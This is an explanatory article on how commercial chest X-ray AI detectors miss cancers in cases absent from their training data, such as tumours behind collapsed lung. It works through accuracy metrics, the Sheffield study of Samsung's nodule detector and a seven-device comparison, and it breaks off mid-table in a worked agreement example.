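# How diagnostic imaging models fail on cases missing from their training data, and how to test for it before use

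## What an imaging model learns and what its training data leave out

A diagnostic imaging model is a computer program that checks a medical image, such as an X-ray, mammogram or CT scan, for signs of disease. Developers collect many thousands of images that doctors have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels, so nobody writes rules for what a tumour looks like. Hospitals use the program's answers to move urgent cases up the reading queue or to give doctors a second opinion.

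Diagnostic imaging models can perform very well on average but still fail on patients unlike those in their training images. An out-of-distribution case is a kind of input that was absent or very rare in the training data. Many such cases come from edge conditions, which are unusual but real clinical situations at or beyond the limit of what the developers built and tested the model for, such as a tumour behind a collapsed part of the lung.

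### From image to finding

Chest-CAD, a chest X-ray detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, works in a fairly typical way. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The software first crops the black borders from the X-ray and resizes it to a standard 1,024 pixels wide and 800 high. A convolutional neural network, which applies small pattern filters to the image in many layers, then turns the image into a list of numbers that summarises its visual features. The last layers use that list to compute a score for each of eight categories, including lungs, heart and bones. If a score is at or above a fixed number, called the operating threshold, the software reports an abnormality and draws a box around its location. It reports nothing for scores below the threshold.

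The network's parameters, millions of numbers adjusted during training, determine how it scores an image. Seventeen radiologists labelled 341,355 cases from 15 US hospitals and clinics. The developers set aside 14,862 of these for tuning and trained the network on the rest. The training procedure took the cases in random batches of 64, compared the network's output with the labels, and adjusted the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the error. It went through the whole set repeatedly and stopped when ten passes had brought no improvement on the tuning cases. The developers then used the tuning cases to choose each threshold and kept it fixed.

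The network was trained only to match the radiologists' labels, so its score predicts how many experts on a panel would mark something as abnormal. That is close to, but not the same as, whether disease is present. A finding that the experts could not see on the film is labeled as absent in the training data.

### Scoring a model

Developers test a model against a reference standard, the judgement or test result they take as the truth. Suppose a hospital has a reference standard for each of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a lung tumour, and runs a detector that gives each patient's X-ray a score from 0 to 100.

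| Score | Patients with a tumour | Patients without a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 25 | 19 |
| 60–79 | 15 | 76 |
| 40–59 | 5 | 95 |
| 20–39 | 3 | 190 |
| 0–19 | 2 | 570 |
| All | 50 | 950 |

With the operating threshold at 60, the model flags 40 of the 50 patients with a tumour, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it flags, is 80%. It does not flag 855 of the 950 patients without a tumour, so its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag, is 90%. Of the 135 patients it flags, 40 have a tumour, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 30%. The other 70% are false alarms because patients without a tumour greatly outnumber those with one. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had tumours, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 7%.

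Moving the threshold to 40 raises the sensitivity to 90% and lowers the specificity to 80%, without changing the model. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* (2026) cites figures for a tuberculosis detector in rural Nigeria, where lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced specificity from 62.8% to 29.8% and increased the number of laboratory tests from 435 to 738. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025) treats outpatients and inpatients separately, weighing sensitivity against the number of alerts in each group. Not every hospital can adjust its threshold. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the maker of a commercial detector had fixed the cut-off at 50 out of 100, and the researchers had no access to scores at or below it.

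The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one patient with a tumour and one without. Counting ties within a band as half, the patient with the tumour has the higher score in 43,510 pairs, so the AUC is 0.916. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

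These figures don't show which ten patients' tumours the model missed at a threshold of 60. Those ten might include the only five patients in the thousand with a tumour behind collapsed lung. The model would then have found 40 of the 45 other tumours and none of these five, but its sensitivity would still be 80%. A good overall score can therefore conceal poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

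### What a test set from the same source can tell

Developers test a finished model on cases that they kept out of training. Chest-CAD reached an AUC of 0.976 on 20,000 such cases, with a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 88.7%. The test cases came from 12 of the 15 sites that had supplied the training cases. This result is good evidence of how the model will perform on new patients from those sites, if they are of a kind that the sites often see. If the source data lack a kind of patient, the training and test cases both lack it too, and the test score doesn't measure how the model performs on such patients.

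In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) write X for the image and Y for the label. Training estimates P(Y|X), the probability of a label given an image, from examples that follow one distribution, P<sub>tr</sub>(X,Y). In the clinic, images and true diagnoses follow another, P<sub>te</sub>(X,Y). The training examples constrain the estimate for images like those they include. The network also produces a number for images unlike any of them, but the training data give no reason to expect that number to be accurate. Castro and colleagues say there are "no guarantees" for kinds of variation that the training data lack. They also note that images in the clinic arrive without a reference standard, so a hospital may be unable to count the errors.

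Ordinary decisions create gaps in the training data. Researchers discard blurred scans, or include only patients who had a biopsy, which doctors order only for lesions that already look suspicious. Gaps can also arise when all the scans come from one place. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares four large public collections, each from a single hospital or clinical centre: 377,110 X-rays from Boston, 224,316 from Stanford, 160,868 from a hospital in Spain and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland.

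Testing a model on images from an outside source helps. On 922 X-rays from the NIH collection, Chest-CAD's AUC was 0.975, almost the same as before. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, found AUCs of 0.90 or more in most such tests. Sensitivity usually fell only modestly, while specificity and calibration, the match between a model's scores and the real frequency of disease, worsened more often. But an outside test set must contain enough unusual cases to measure how the model performs on them. Anderson and colleagues broke down their own results only for specific abnormalities that appeared in more than 20 cases.

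### Four ways to fall outside the training data

Sometimes a condition is absent from the training data. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for chest X-ray models in which the organisers withheld the labels for six findings from training, including goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland) and scoliosis (a curved spine), and then tested whether the models could recognise them. An ordinary classifier has no output for a condition outside its list of labels. At best, it raises the score for something that looks similar. Test cases are also hard to find. The organisers picked 159 candidates from the NIH collection, but only 79 remained after they required two radiologists to confirm the finding.

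A condition can also be present in the training data but rare. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues re-examined a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 by sorting 643 fractures by type. The model's sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% on the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% on the 81 fractures labelled cervical, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Rarity alone doesn't explain these lower figures, because the model caught about 96% of subtrochanteric fractures, which occur lower down the bone and were rarer, at 29. A model may still detect a rare type well if it looks distinctive, but a subtle type is difficult to detect however common it is.

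Training data can also contain many examples of a condition but tie it to a misleading feature. In one public collection, most of the X-rays labelled pneumothorax also show a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, so a model can score well by relying on the tube. A feature that accompanies a disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it is called a shortcut. Here, the data underrepresent patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain.

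Finally, the training data may include the disease but not the scanner, the patient's position or the population. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), researchers applied one threshold to breast X-rays from several makers' machines. The model flagged 23.5% of cases on Siemens machines and 5.0% on Philips machines. Of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, it missed 16, including 12 on Philips machines, though the drop in sensitivity on those machines was not statistically significant. Castro and colleagues call this kind of change "acquisition shift" and a change in the patients "population shift". *From Adults to Children* (2026) examines population shift when chest X-ray models for adults are used on children. The researchers could compare only five findings, because the adult and paediatric collections shared no other labels.

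### Two conditions called collapsed lung

Doctors and patients use "collapsed lung" to mean either pneumothorax, in which air collects where there should be none, or lobar collapse, in which part of the lung loses its air. The two look nearly opposite on an X-ray because air appears black and dense tissue appears white.

Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. The air separates two membranes that normally lie against each other, and the lung shrinks inward. On an upright film, according to Radiopaedia's *Pneumothorax*, a very thin, sharp white line marks the edge of the lung, with no lung markings beyond it and a darker space outside. The effects range from negligible to fatal. Doctors may only watch a small pneumothorax, while a large one usually needs a chest drain. Radiopaedia describes pneumothorax as usually easy to spot on an upright film if one looks for it, but Radiology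 Masterclass' *Subtle pneumothorax* warns that the pencil-thin line is often difficult to see. Both can be right, because visibility depends on the size of the pneumothorax and the patient's position. When the patient lies flat, a small pocket of air rises to the front of the chest and no longer outlines the side of the lung.

Lobar collapse is the loss of air from a lobe, one of the sections of a lung. It usually happens when something blocks the bronchus, the airway that supplies the lobe, and the body absorbs the air beyond the blockage. The cause may be a mucus plug, an inhaled object, a misplaced breathing tube or a tumour. Radiopaedia's *Lobar lung collapse* describes the collapsed lobe as a white triangle or pyramid with its tip towards the hilum, the root of the lung where the airways and vessels enter. Neighbouring structures move to fill the space. The fissures between lobes shift,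 the diaphragm rises on that side, and the heart and windpipe may move towards the collapse. *The missing hilum* (2025) notes that a long-standing collapse may show no white area, in which case the radiologist can identify it only from the displaced structures.

A lung tumour shows up on an X-ray because it is denser than the air-filled lung around it. In a collapsed lobe, the surrounding lung is dense too, and the tumour's outline can disappear. Even CT, which is far more detailed, does not always show it. Safai Zadeh, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Contrast-Enhanced Ultrasound (CEUS)*, examined 54 patients who had a cancer near the centre of the chest and collapsed lung beyond it. In 13 of them (24%), CT with injected contrast dye could not separate the tumour from the collapsed lung. All of these patients had confirmed cancer, so the 24% is not a rate for everyone with a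 collapsed lobe.

The same collapse is also a reason to look for a tumour. Radiology Masterclass presents a patient with a collapsed right lower lobe. The film did not show the mass clearly, but a camera examination of the airways found a cancer blocking the bronchus. Radiology Masterclass advises suspecting malignancy whenever an adult's lobe collapses. Occasionally the film shows both the collapse and the mass. *Chest imaging using signs, symbols, and naturalistic images* (Chiarenza, Esposto Ultimo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the Golden S sign, in which the edge of a collapsed right upper lobe and the bulge of a mass at the hilum together trace an S.

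A radiologist who sees the collapse asks what blocked the airway, but a model can connect collapse with a tumour only if it learned to in training. If the labels mark visible nodules and masses, the Radiology Masterclass film has almost nothing to mark, and it could enter the training data as an X-ray without a tumour. To teach the link, developers would need many collapsed lobes with labels from later tests, such as biopsies. This is close to what Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift, where the same disease appears differently in the body. They argue that nobody can correct for it without strong assumptions about what the difference is.

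### Unit tests and scenario analysis

Programmers have long had a similar problem with software that handles everyday input but breaks on unusual input. One of their tools is the unit test, which checks a single piece of a program in isolation. The programmer chooses an input, specifies the correct output in advance, and reruns the test after every change. For example, a function that calculates a patient's age might be tested with a birthday on 29 February. A pass shows that the function handles that input but doesn't guarantee that it handles inputs nobody thought to test. The equivalent for an imaging model is a small set of cases of one specific situation, such as a pneumothorax without a drain, with the required result set in advance.

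In safety engineering, scenario analysis means listing the plausible circumstances in which a system will have to work and asking how it could fail in each, how badly, and who would notice. Failure mode and effects analysis is a related, more formal method. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has published material that could serve as a starting point for analyzing a pneumothorax detector this way. Its radiologists list X-rays of patients lying flat, chest tubes both present and recently removed, lung diseases that resemble a pneumothorax, and skin folds, which they call the most common cause of false alarms. They also explain that if the detector reports a pneumothorax and no radiologist is available, an alert goes to the doctor who ordered the X-ray. If the detector misses a pneumothorax in a patient lying flat in intensive care, no alert goes out, and the X-ray waits its normal turn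 in the queue.

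## A lung nodule detector that missed cancers behind collapsed lung

Auto Lung Nodule Detection is a program that runs on Samsung's digital X-ray machines. It circles lung nodules, which are spots less than 30 mm across that can be early cancers. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* (2023), Maiter, Hocking and colleagues ran it on the chest X-rays of more than 5,500 patients in Sheffield, England. The cancers it missed included four in which a tumour had blocked an airway and part of the lung had collapsed. The researchers knew roughly what the training images contained, and they reviewed the errors to see what the software had marked and what it had missed.

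### The training images

The developers trained the software, a convolutional neural network, on 17,210 X-rays from a single South Korean centre, of which 79.7% were normal and 20.3% showed cancerous nodules. *Performance of Deep Learning Model in Detecting Operable Lung Cancer* (Cha, Chung and colleagues, 2019) almost certainly describes the same set, since the proportions agree and the total differs by one image. That paper reports 13,711 normal X-rays and 3,500 that showed 5,700 nodules between them, all confirmed by CT. The developers then used augmentation to expand the set to 600,000 images, or about 35 versions of each X-ray. Augmentation usually means adding copies with small changes, such as a shift or a rotation. This can make a network less sensitive to how a patient stands, but every copy still shows a normal chest or one with nodules.

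Maiter and colleagues report that the set had no masses (lesions larger than 30 mm) and no secondary signs of cancer, such as fluid around the lung or enlarged lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. They count lobar collapse among these signs. The set also had no non-cancerous disease, such as emphysema, although smoking causes both emphysema and lung cancer and many patients at risk of one have the other. The researchers could not find out exactly what the developers had accepted as "normal", so they don't know whether the normal X-rays included rotated films, unusual anatomy or age-related changes.

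The developers' main test before the Sheffield study had the same gaps. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network–based Software Improves Radiologist Detection of Malignant Lung Nodules*, published by Sim, Chung and colleagues in 2020, used 600 X-rays with lung cancer and 200 normal ones from four hospitals in South Korea, Germany and the United States. All the nodules measured between 1 and 3 cm, according to Physics World's *Deep learning helps radiologists detect lung cancer on chest X-rays*. The software on its own found 67.3% of them. Its sensitivity ranged from 51.1% to 79.1% across the four hospitals' images, with 0.10 to 0.30 false positives per image. Twelve radiologists also read the X-rays, and their average sensitivity rose from 65.1% to 70.3% when they reread them with the software's marks.

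This was a reasonable test of whether the software could help radiologists find small nodules. But it included no patients with a collapsed lobe, so it could not measure what happens in those cases.

### The test in Sheffield

The Sheffield researchers included every adult chest X-ray that family doctors had requested between July 2020 and February 2021 and that was taken in the standard back-to-front view on one of three Samsung machines running the software. This gave 5,722 X-rays from 5,592 patients. The software processed each X-ray as it was taken and sent the result to a research archive that the treating doctors could not see, so its errors did not affect anyone's care. Samsung provided the software free for the study.

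The researchers' main reference standard was the decisions of the hospital's lung cancer team, specialists who agree on each diagnosis. They searched the team's records up to six months after the last X-ray and found 92 patients with cancer, or 1.6%. They counted a cancer as found only if the software circled the right place. On one X-ray, the software circled a pacemaker and missed a cancerous nodule near the root of the left lung, which would have counted as a success in a test that checked only whether the software had flagged the X-ray.

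The researchers scored the radiologists' original reports against the same diagnoses. The counts of cancers found in this table follow from the published percentages.

| | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 92 | 56 | 61 |
| Sensitivity | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| Specificity | 83.3% | 98.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 5.6% | 35.7% |
| X-rays flagged | 999 | 171 |
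| False positives | 943 | 110 |

The difference in sensitivity is five cancers. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true values that fit the data, are 50.1% to 70.9% for the software and 55.7% to 75.8% for the reports. They overlap too much to tell from this study which finds more cancers. The difference in false positives is far too large to be due to chance. If the hospital had sent every flagged patient for a CT scan, the software would have led to 5.8 times as many scans as the reports and found slightly fewer cancers.

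The software also had a negative predictive value of 99.2%, meaning that 99.2% of the patients it did not flag had no cancer diagnosis. But so few patients in the study had cancer that a program that never flagged anyone would have scored 98.4%.

The comparison favours the radiologists in some ways. They could report anything suspicious, including a mass or a collapsed lobe, and 58.5% of their reports mentioned earlier images of the same patient. The software was given one image and could report only one kind of finding. A chest radiologist who later reviewed the 92 X-rays judged that the cancer was visible on only 75. Of those 75 cancers, the software found 51 (68.0%) and the radiologists found 60 (80.0%).

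### The cancers it missed

The published counts of missed cancers differ by two. In their failure analysis, Maiter and colleagues count 34 missed cancers, 22 of them visible on the X-ray. But a sensitivity of 60.9% means that the software found 56 of the 92 cancers and missed 36. Subtracting the 943 false positives from the 999 flagged X-rays also gives 56 found. The software found 51 of the 75 visible cancers, which leaves 24 missed, not 22. It looks as if two visible cancers were left out of the failure analysis, but the researchers do not explain the difference.

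They sorted the 22 visible cancers by what the X-ray showed:

| What the X-ray showed | Missed cancers |
|---|---|
| Mass larger than 30 mm | 14 |
| Lung collapse caused by an obstructing tumour | 4 |
| One or more cancerous nodules | 3 |
| Fluid around the lung caused by cancer | 2 |
| Persistent consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or tissue) | 2 |

The rows sum to 25, so some of the 22 X-rays must appear in more than one. For example, a tumour that collapsed a lobe could also have been large enough to count as a mass. Only three of the X-rays fell under nodules, the one thing the developers had trained the software to detect. Readers cannot see this pattern from the overall sensitivity of 60.9%, a problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called hidden stratification.

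The four collapse cases, 18.2% of the 22 misses analyzed, show that the software can miss such cancers in ordinary practice. They don't show how often it does, because the failure analysis covers only the software's errors, not any cancers with lung collapse that it found. Even if it found none and missed all four, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 40% to 100%. If it found four others, the miss rate would be 50%, with an interval from about 16% to 84%. With the two cancers that dropped out included, collapse would account for 17% of the visible misses if neither was a collapse case, and 25% if both were.

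Four patients at one hospital are too few to judge how well this product performs on collapsed lobes, let alone how well other products do. A hospital that wants to measure the miss rate for a rare condition has to collect cases of it deliberately.

### Why a collapsed lobe gets no circle

Nobody in Sheffield examined the inside of the network, so the explanation has to come from how it was trained. Training rewards a nodule detector for a high output where there is a nodule and a low output everywhere else. The network can reduce its error by responding to what most nodules have in common, which is a small, roughly round white patch with dark lung around it.

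The Japanese company LPIXEL has written a similar description of its own detector, which, according to *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Humans for Detecting Lung Tumors on Radiographs?*, is designed to find areas that are 0.5 to 3 cm in size, solid, close to circular and clear of other organs. Samsung's network learned its criteria from training images, which would have led it to similar ones, though the details may differ.

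A collapsed lobe is solid like a nodule but otherwise looks different. It appears as a white triangle that is usually several times larger than a nodule and often merges with the outline of the heart or diaphragm. The training images did contain large white areas, such as the heart, diaphragm and spine, but these appeared in both normal and cancer X-rays, so the network probably learned to ignore them. A collapsed left lower lobe lies behind the heart, where it adds more white to an area that is already white.

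The tumour inside the collapsed lobe may well be the size of a nodule, but it no longer has dark surroundings to make its edge visible. Its position probably also makes it harder to detect. A tumour that blocks the airway to a whole lobe sits near the root of the lung, and *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence for detecting operable lung cancer on chest radiographs* (2024) reports that AI detected nodules more easily in the upper and outer parts of the lung. In that study, which used a different set of patients with operable cancers, position did not affect detection of lesions larger than 4 cm.

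A radiologist can overcome these problems by treating the collapse itself as a reason to suspect a tumour. The network could not learn that link because its training data contained no collapsed lobes, and a sign such as a shifted windpipe would not have helped it find a nodule in an otherwise healthy lung.

The software's output is also easy to misread. It is a yes or no for whether a suspicious nodule is present, so "no" is arguably correct for a collapsed lobe with no visible nodule, but a doctor gets the same "no" for a healthy chest. The software processed all 5,722 X-rays without rejecting any, so its output didn't show which patients it had been trained to assess and which it had not.

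### The false positives and what might explain them

The software flagged 943 X-rays from patients without a cancer diagnosis. It had marked normal anatomy in 69.9% of them and a non-cancerous disease in 31.2%, and the flag had a technical cause in 4.8%. These categories overlap. The software circled nipples, the ends of the first ribs, old rib fractures, pacemakers and a breast implant. Radiologists had reported only 7.8% of these X-rays as abnormal.

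Gaps in the training set account for some of this. An old scar or a healed fracture can look like a small white spot, and a network that has seen white spots only as cancers has had no chance to learn that some are harmless. But gaps can't explain the rib ends, because the first ribs appear on every chest X-ray, including the 13,711 normal ones in the training set. Maiter and colleagues suggest that the normal X-rays may have been too few or too alike to cover the variation that age and anatomy produce. This is plausible, but they had no way to check it.

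The researchers offer two further explanations, with weaker evidence. The first is that about 20% of the training X-rays showed cancer, compared with 1.6% in Sheffield, which they think may have made the software report nodules too often. But the low positive predictive value could arise without any fault in the training, because positive predictive value falls when fewer of the patients tested have cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software would have a positive predictive value of about 92% on a test set in which 75% of patients had cancer, as in the earlier four-hospital test. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, tested a different company's detector on 5,485 people from a US lung screening trial. It had a sensitivity of 94% for cancer and a specificity of 83%, but its positive predictive value was only 3%.

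Whether the training mix also raised the false positive rate is a separate question. The Sheffield rate was 0.18 per image, well within the range of 0.10 to 0.30 in the earlier test. A higher operating threshold might have removed many of the false positives while missing some cancers, but the researchers couldn't test this because the software gave them only a yes or a no, without a score.

The other explanation is that the patient populations differed. The developers trained the network on South Korean patients, and 79.0% of the Sheffield patients were white. Other researchers have shown that networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, so normal chests may differ between populations in ways that affect a detector. But the Sheffield study did not compare the software's accuracy between ethnic groups. There is also no clear drop in sensitivity to explain, because the Sheffield figures,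 60.9% overall and 68.0% for visible cancers, are both within the range from the earlier test, although that test counted nodules and the Sheffield study counted patients.

That leaves the missing disease categories as the best-supported explanation for the missed cancers, because the errors occurred in the kinds of cases the training data lacked. This is still an inference. Confirming it would require retraining the network with masses and collapsed lobes included and running it on the same patients again, which a hospital with a finished commercial product can't do.

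### A faulty model or the wrong patients

The US FDA cleared the software in August 2021 to mark suspected nodules from 10 to 30 mm across. Under the clearance document, reproduced by Innolitics, the software is a second reader, which doctors switch on only after finishing a first reading. Under the same document, it "cannot be used on the patients who have lung lesions other than abnormal nodules".

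Under this wording, most of the missed cancers are outside the product's purpose. The software was not meant to find masses or collapsed lobes, and the Sheffield researchers tested it alone, on every patient. In intended use, the radiologist would see the collapsed lobe first, order a CT scan and disregard the software. An advisory committee of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, made a similar point in its *Committee discussion* of chest X-ray software. The members objected that studies comparing software alone with radiologists alone do not reflect how hospitals would use it.

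This defence has problems. The FDA's wording applies in the United States, and the agency issued it after the Sheffield hospital had taken its X-rays. In Britain, NICE's *Artificial Intelligence software for analysing chest X-ray images* (2022) describes the same product as a tool for nodules of 10 to 30 mm and mentions no excluded patients. NICE was considering the product for finding suspected lung cancer, and the same document lists collapsed lung among the signs of lung cancer.

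A more basic difficulty is that a hospital can't apply the exclusion until someone has read the X-ray, because that is how it learns that a patient has a mass or a collapsed lobe. In its announcement of the clearance, Samsung (2021) advertised an option to run the software automatically as soon as the machine has taken the image, and put the exclusion in a footnote. A doctor who then recognises the collapse can disregard the result, but that doctor didn't need help. A doctor who overlooks the collapse may take the absence of marks as agreement, even though the software was not meant for that patient. The NICE committee had a similar concern, that clinicians may notice less on an X-ray that software has already labelled normal.

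The narrow scope was also a choice. The FDA has cleared another detector, VisiRad XR, for nodules and masses from 6 to 60 mm, and NICE's 2022 document describes a product, ChestLink, that covers lobar collapse. A product that lists more findings may not detect them well, but its developers have to collect examples of them and test on those examples.

The argument about intended purpose explains only part of what went wrong. Patients with normal chests were within the software's intended use, yet it circled ribs and nipples on their X-rays. It also did poorly at finding nodules. In a second comparison, Maiter and colleagues left out masses and secondary signs and used only the suspicious nodules in the radiologists' reports as the reference standard. The software's sensitivity was 54.5%, or about 55 of 101 X-rays. Some of those nodules may have been smaller than 10 mm, and not every suspicious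 nodule is cancer, so this figure is an imperfect measure of performance within the approved use. The result still makes it hard to argue that the software worked as intended and was only used on the wrong patients.

Under the American wording, it is fair to describe the four patients with collapsed lungs as "outside the intended purpose" of the software. That description does more to settle who is responsible than to protect patients, because a hospital that runs the software on all its chest X-rays will also run it on those showing collapsed lobes. The NICE committee found no published evidence on Samsung's product in patients referred by family doctors, and it recommended that the health service use all software of this type only in research.

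## Seven commercial cancer detectors on the same patients

Samsung's software was trained only on X-rays of nodules and normal chests, so a product with broader training might have caught the cancers it missed in Sheffield. Ahmed Maiter, who led that test, later tested seven other companies' devices on X-rays from the same hospital, and the journal *Radiology* published the results in May 2026. The devices' results varied widely. On one X-ray with a textbook sign of a tumour behind a collapsed lobe, three of them reported nothing.

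### The comparison

The products were Annalise Enterprise CXR, ChestView, InferRead DR Chest, TechCare Chest, ChestEye, qXR and Rayscape CXR. All seven have the CE mark, which allows their sale in Europe, but only qXR has FDA clearance, according to Hall (2026) in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*. The researchers anonymised the results, as RT Medical notes, so a hospital can't use them to pick a product.

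Each device read one X-ray from each of 5,235 adults whose family doctors had referred them between July 2020 and February 2021. The hospital, months and type of referral match those of the single-device study by Maiter and colleagues, so most of the patients are almost certainly the same. The hospital's lung cancer team had confirmed cancer in 1.6% of the 5,235 patients. In 72 patients (1.4%), the tumour was visible on the X-ray in retrospect, and the figures below use those 72 as the reference standard. The figures come from AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* and *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection*, except for the counts of cancers found and the radiologists' positive predictive value, which were calculated from the published percentages.

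| | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (six devices) | 0.80 | 0.94 | – |
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Visible cancers found, out of 72 | 15 | 56 | 43 |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% | about 37% |
| False positives beyond the radiologists' | 10 | 2,039 | – |

The lowest and highest values in each row can come from different devices, so a column doesn't describe a single product. Three devices found more of the tumours than the radiologists had reported, and four found fewer. All seven produced more false positives than the radiologists. If every extra false positive led to a CT scan, the added cost to the hospital would range from £1,200 to £244,000, depending on the device.

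The devices were compared with strong readers, since seven chest specialists had written 91.0% of the radiologists' reports. But the radiologists' 59.7% counts only reports of a tumour. In the single-device study, radiologists got credit for reporting anything suspicious, including a collapsed lobe, and by that measure they had found 80.0% of the visible cancers in largely the same patients. The best device's 77.8% looks less impressive beside that figure. Some of the devices' detections may also have been marks in the wrong place, because the researchers did not measure accuracy lesion by lesion.

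For a typical device among the seven, about 71% of false alarms came from mistaking another disease for a tumour, whereas those from Samsung's software mostly marked normal anatomy.

An earlier comparison had made such products look better. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study four out of seven AI algorithms offer better lung nodule detection* reports that four of seven products outperformed the average of 17 radiologists. But 144 of the 386 patients in that comparison (37%) had a nodule, while the Sheffield radiologists reported a tumour on only 2.2% of X-rays.

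### A collapsed lobe with the wrong label

The X-ray that three devices failed on came from an 86-year-old woman with a Golden S sign, the S-shaped outline of a collapsed right upper lobe and a mass at the root of the lung. Ross Golden described the sign in 1925 in patients with lung cancer. Enlarged lymph nodes can also produce it, so it doesn't prove lung cancer, but the researchers call this example highly suggestive of the disease.

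A fourth device outlined the abnormal area and labelled it segmental collapse (loss of air from part of a lobe). Nothing else in the output would raise suspicion of cancer, according to the researchers' comment reproduced in AuntMinnie. The published example gives no results for the other three devices.

This fourth device found the right place and correctly reported that the lung had lost air. But even the exact label, "right upper lobe collapse", could have left the cancer undiagnosed, because it doesn't include the cause, which could be a mucus plug or a tumour. If the hospital sends patients to CT only when the software reports a tumour, this patient waits in the ordinary queue, with a label that may make the X-ray seem already explained.

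Doctors also see a lot of lung collapse that doesn't matter. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial tools on 1,707 X-rays from a hospital in Ankara, each paired with a CT scan. The CT scans showed roughly 920 areas of atelectasis (lung tissue that has lost its air). About 555 of these were thin bands or small patches that the researchers did not count as visible on the X-ray. Someone used to atelectasis like this could easily read "segmental collapse" as a minor finding.

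A hospital could deal with the labelling problem without retraining anything by treating every reported lobar collapse in an adult as a reason to look for a tumour. That would mean more CT scans, and it would not help with the three devices that reported nothing. It also works only if the device has a label for collapse. One of the two tools in Ankara reported collapse (atelectasis) as a separate category, but the other could only label it as an opacity or a consolidation.

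A label of infection can mislead in the same way as a label of collapse. One of the seven Sheffield devices marked two nodules in a 77-year-old woman as infection, which could lead a doctor to treat her for infection and wait.

### Different thresholds or different abilities

Two devices can disagree about a patient because their makers chose different operating thresholds, or because one network is better at telling cancer from everything else. A hospital may be able to adjust the threshold but not the network itself.

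The AUC helps to separate these explanations because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Six of the seven devices gave scores as well as yes-or-no answers, and their AUCs differed significantly in nine of the 15 possible pairs. The yes-or-no results differed in 39 of 44 comparisons. Some devices therefore probably ranked patients about equally well and differed mainly in the thresholds their makers had set, although with only 72 cancers a real difference in AUC could go undetected. Thresholds can't explain the gap between the lowest AUC, 0.80, and the highest, 0.94. The weakest device ranked a patient with cancer below one without it about 20% of the time, and the strongest about 6%.

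The lowest positive predictive value among the devices was 1.5%, and the lowest accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, was 58.7%. Both figures fit the device with the lowest specificity if it found about 32 of the 72 cancers and raised some 2,100 false alarms. The highest positive predictive value was 28.4%. Every device raised at least 80 or so false alarms, so the device that reached 28.4% must also have found at least 32 cancers. No device found more than 56 cancers, so it can't have raised more than about 140 false alarms. One product therefore apparently raised some fifteen times as many false alarms as another without finding more cancers. If the two had ranked patients equally well, the one with the looser threshold would have found more.

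Hall quotes the researchers' argument that the devices varied in similar ways across all 5,235 patients and within the 72 with visible cancer, so the cause was "inherent differences in model performance rather than prevalence effects". This is a good reason to rule out prevalence, but different thresholds could still explain the variation, because a device with a strict threshold would flag fewer patients in both groups.

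To learn whether the threshold caused a particular miss, someone has to look at the score or try another threshold. In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested four commercial tools on 2,040 consecutive adults at four Danish hospitals, running one tool at two thresholds. That tool found a very subtle pneumothorax at the top of a 78-year-old man's right lung at the high-sensitivity threshold but missed it at the high-specificity one. The network was the same in both runs, so only the threshold can explain the miss. The other three tools missed the pneumothorax at their makers' settings, and they may have scored it just under the threshold or close to zero.

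It is also unclear whether the threshold explains the missed cancer in the woman with the Golden S sign. If a device scored her X-ray just below its threshold, a lower threshold would have caught the cancer but caused more false alarms in other patients. If the score was close to that of a healthy chest, no practical threshold would have caught it. In Ankara, one tool was more sensitive for nodules and the other more specific, which is what two equally good networks with different thresholds would produce. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues used the makers' default settings, so their comparison can't show whether the tools differed in ability or only in threshold.

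### How far the devices agreed

The Sheffield researchers calculated a Fleiss kappa of 0.24 for agreement between the devices. This statistic measures how much more often several raters agree than they would by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance.

Suppose three devices each read the X-rays of the same ten patients. They form three pairs, and a pair agrees on a patient if both devices flag the X-ray or neither does.

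| Devices that flag the patient | Patients | Agreeing pairs per patient | Agreeing pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
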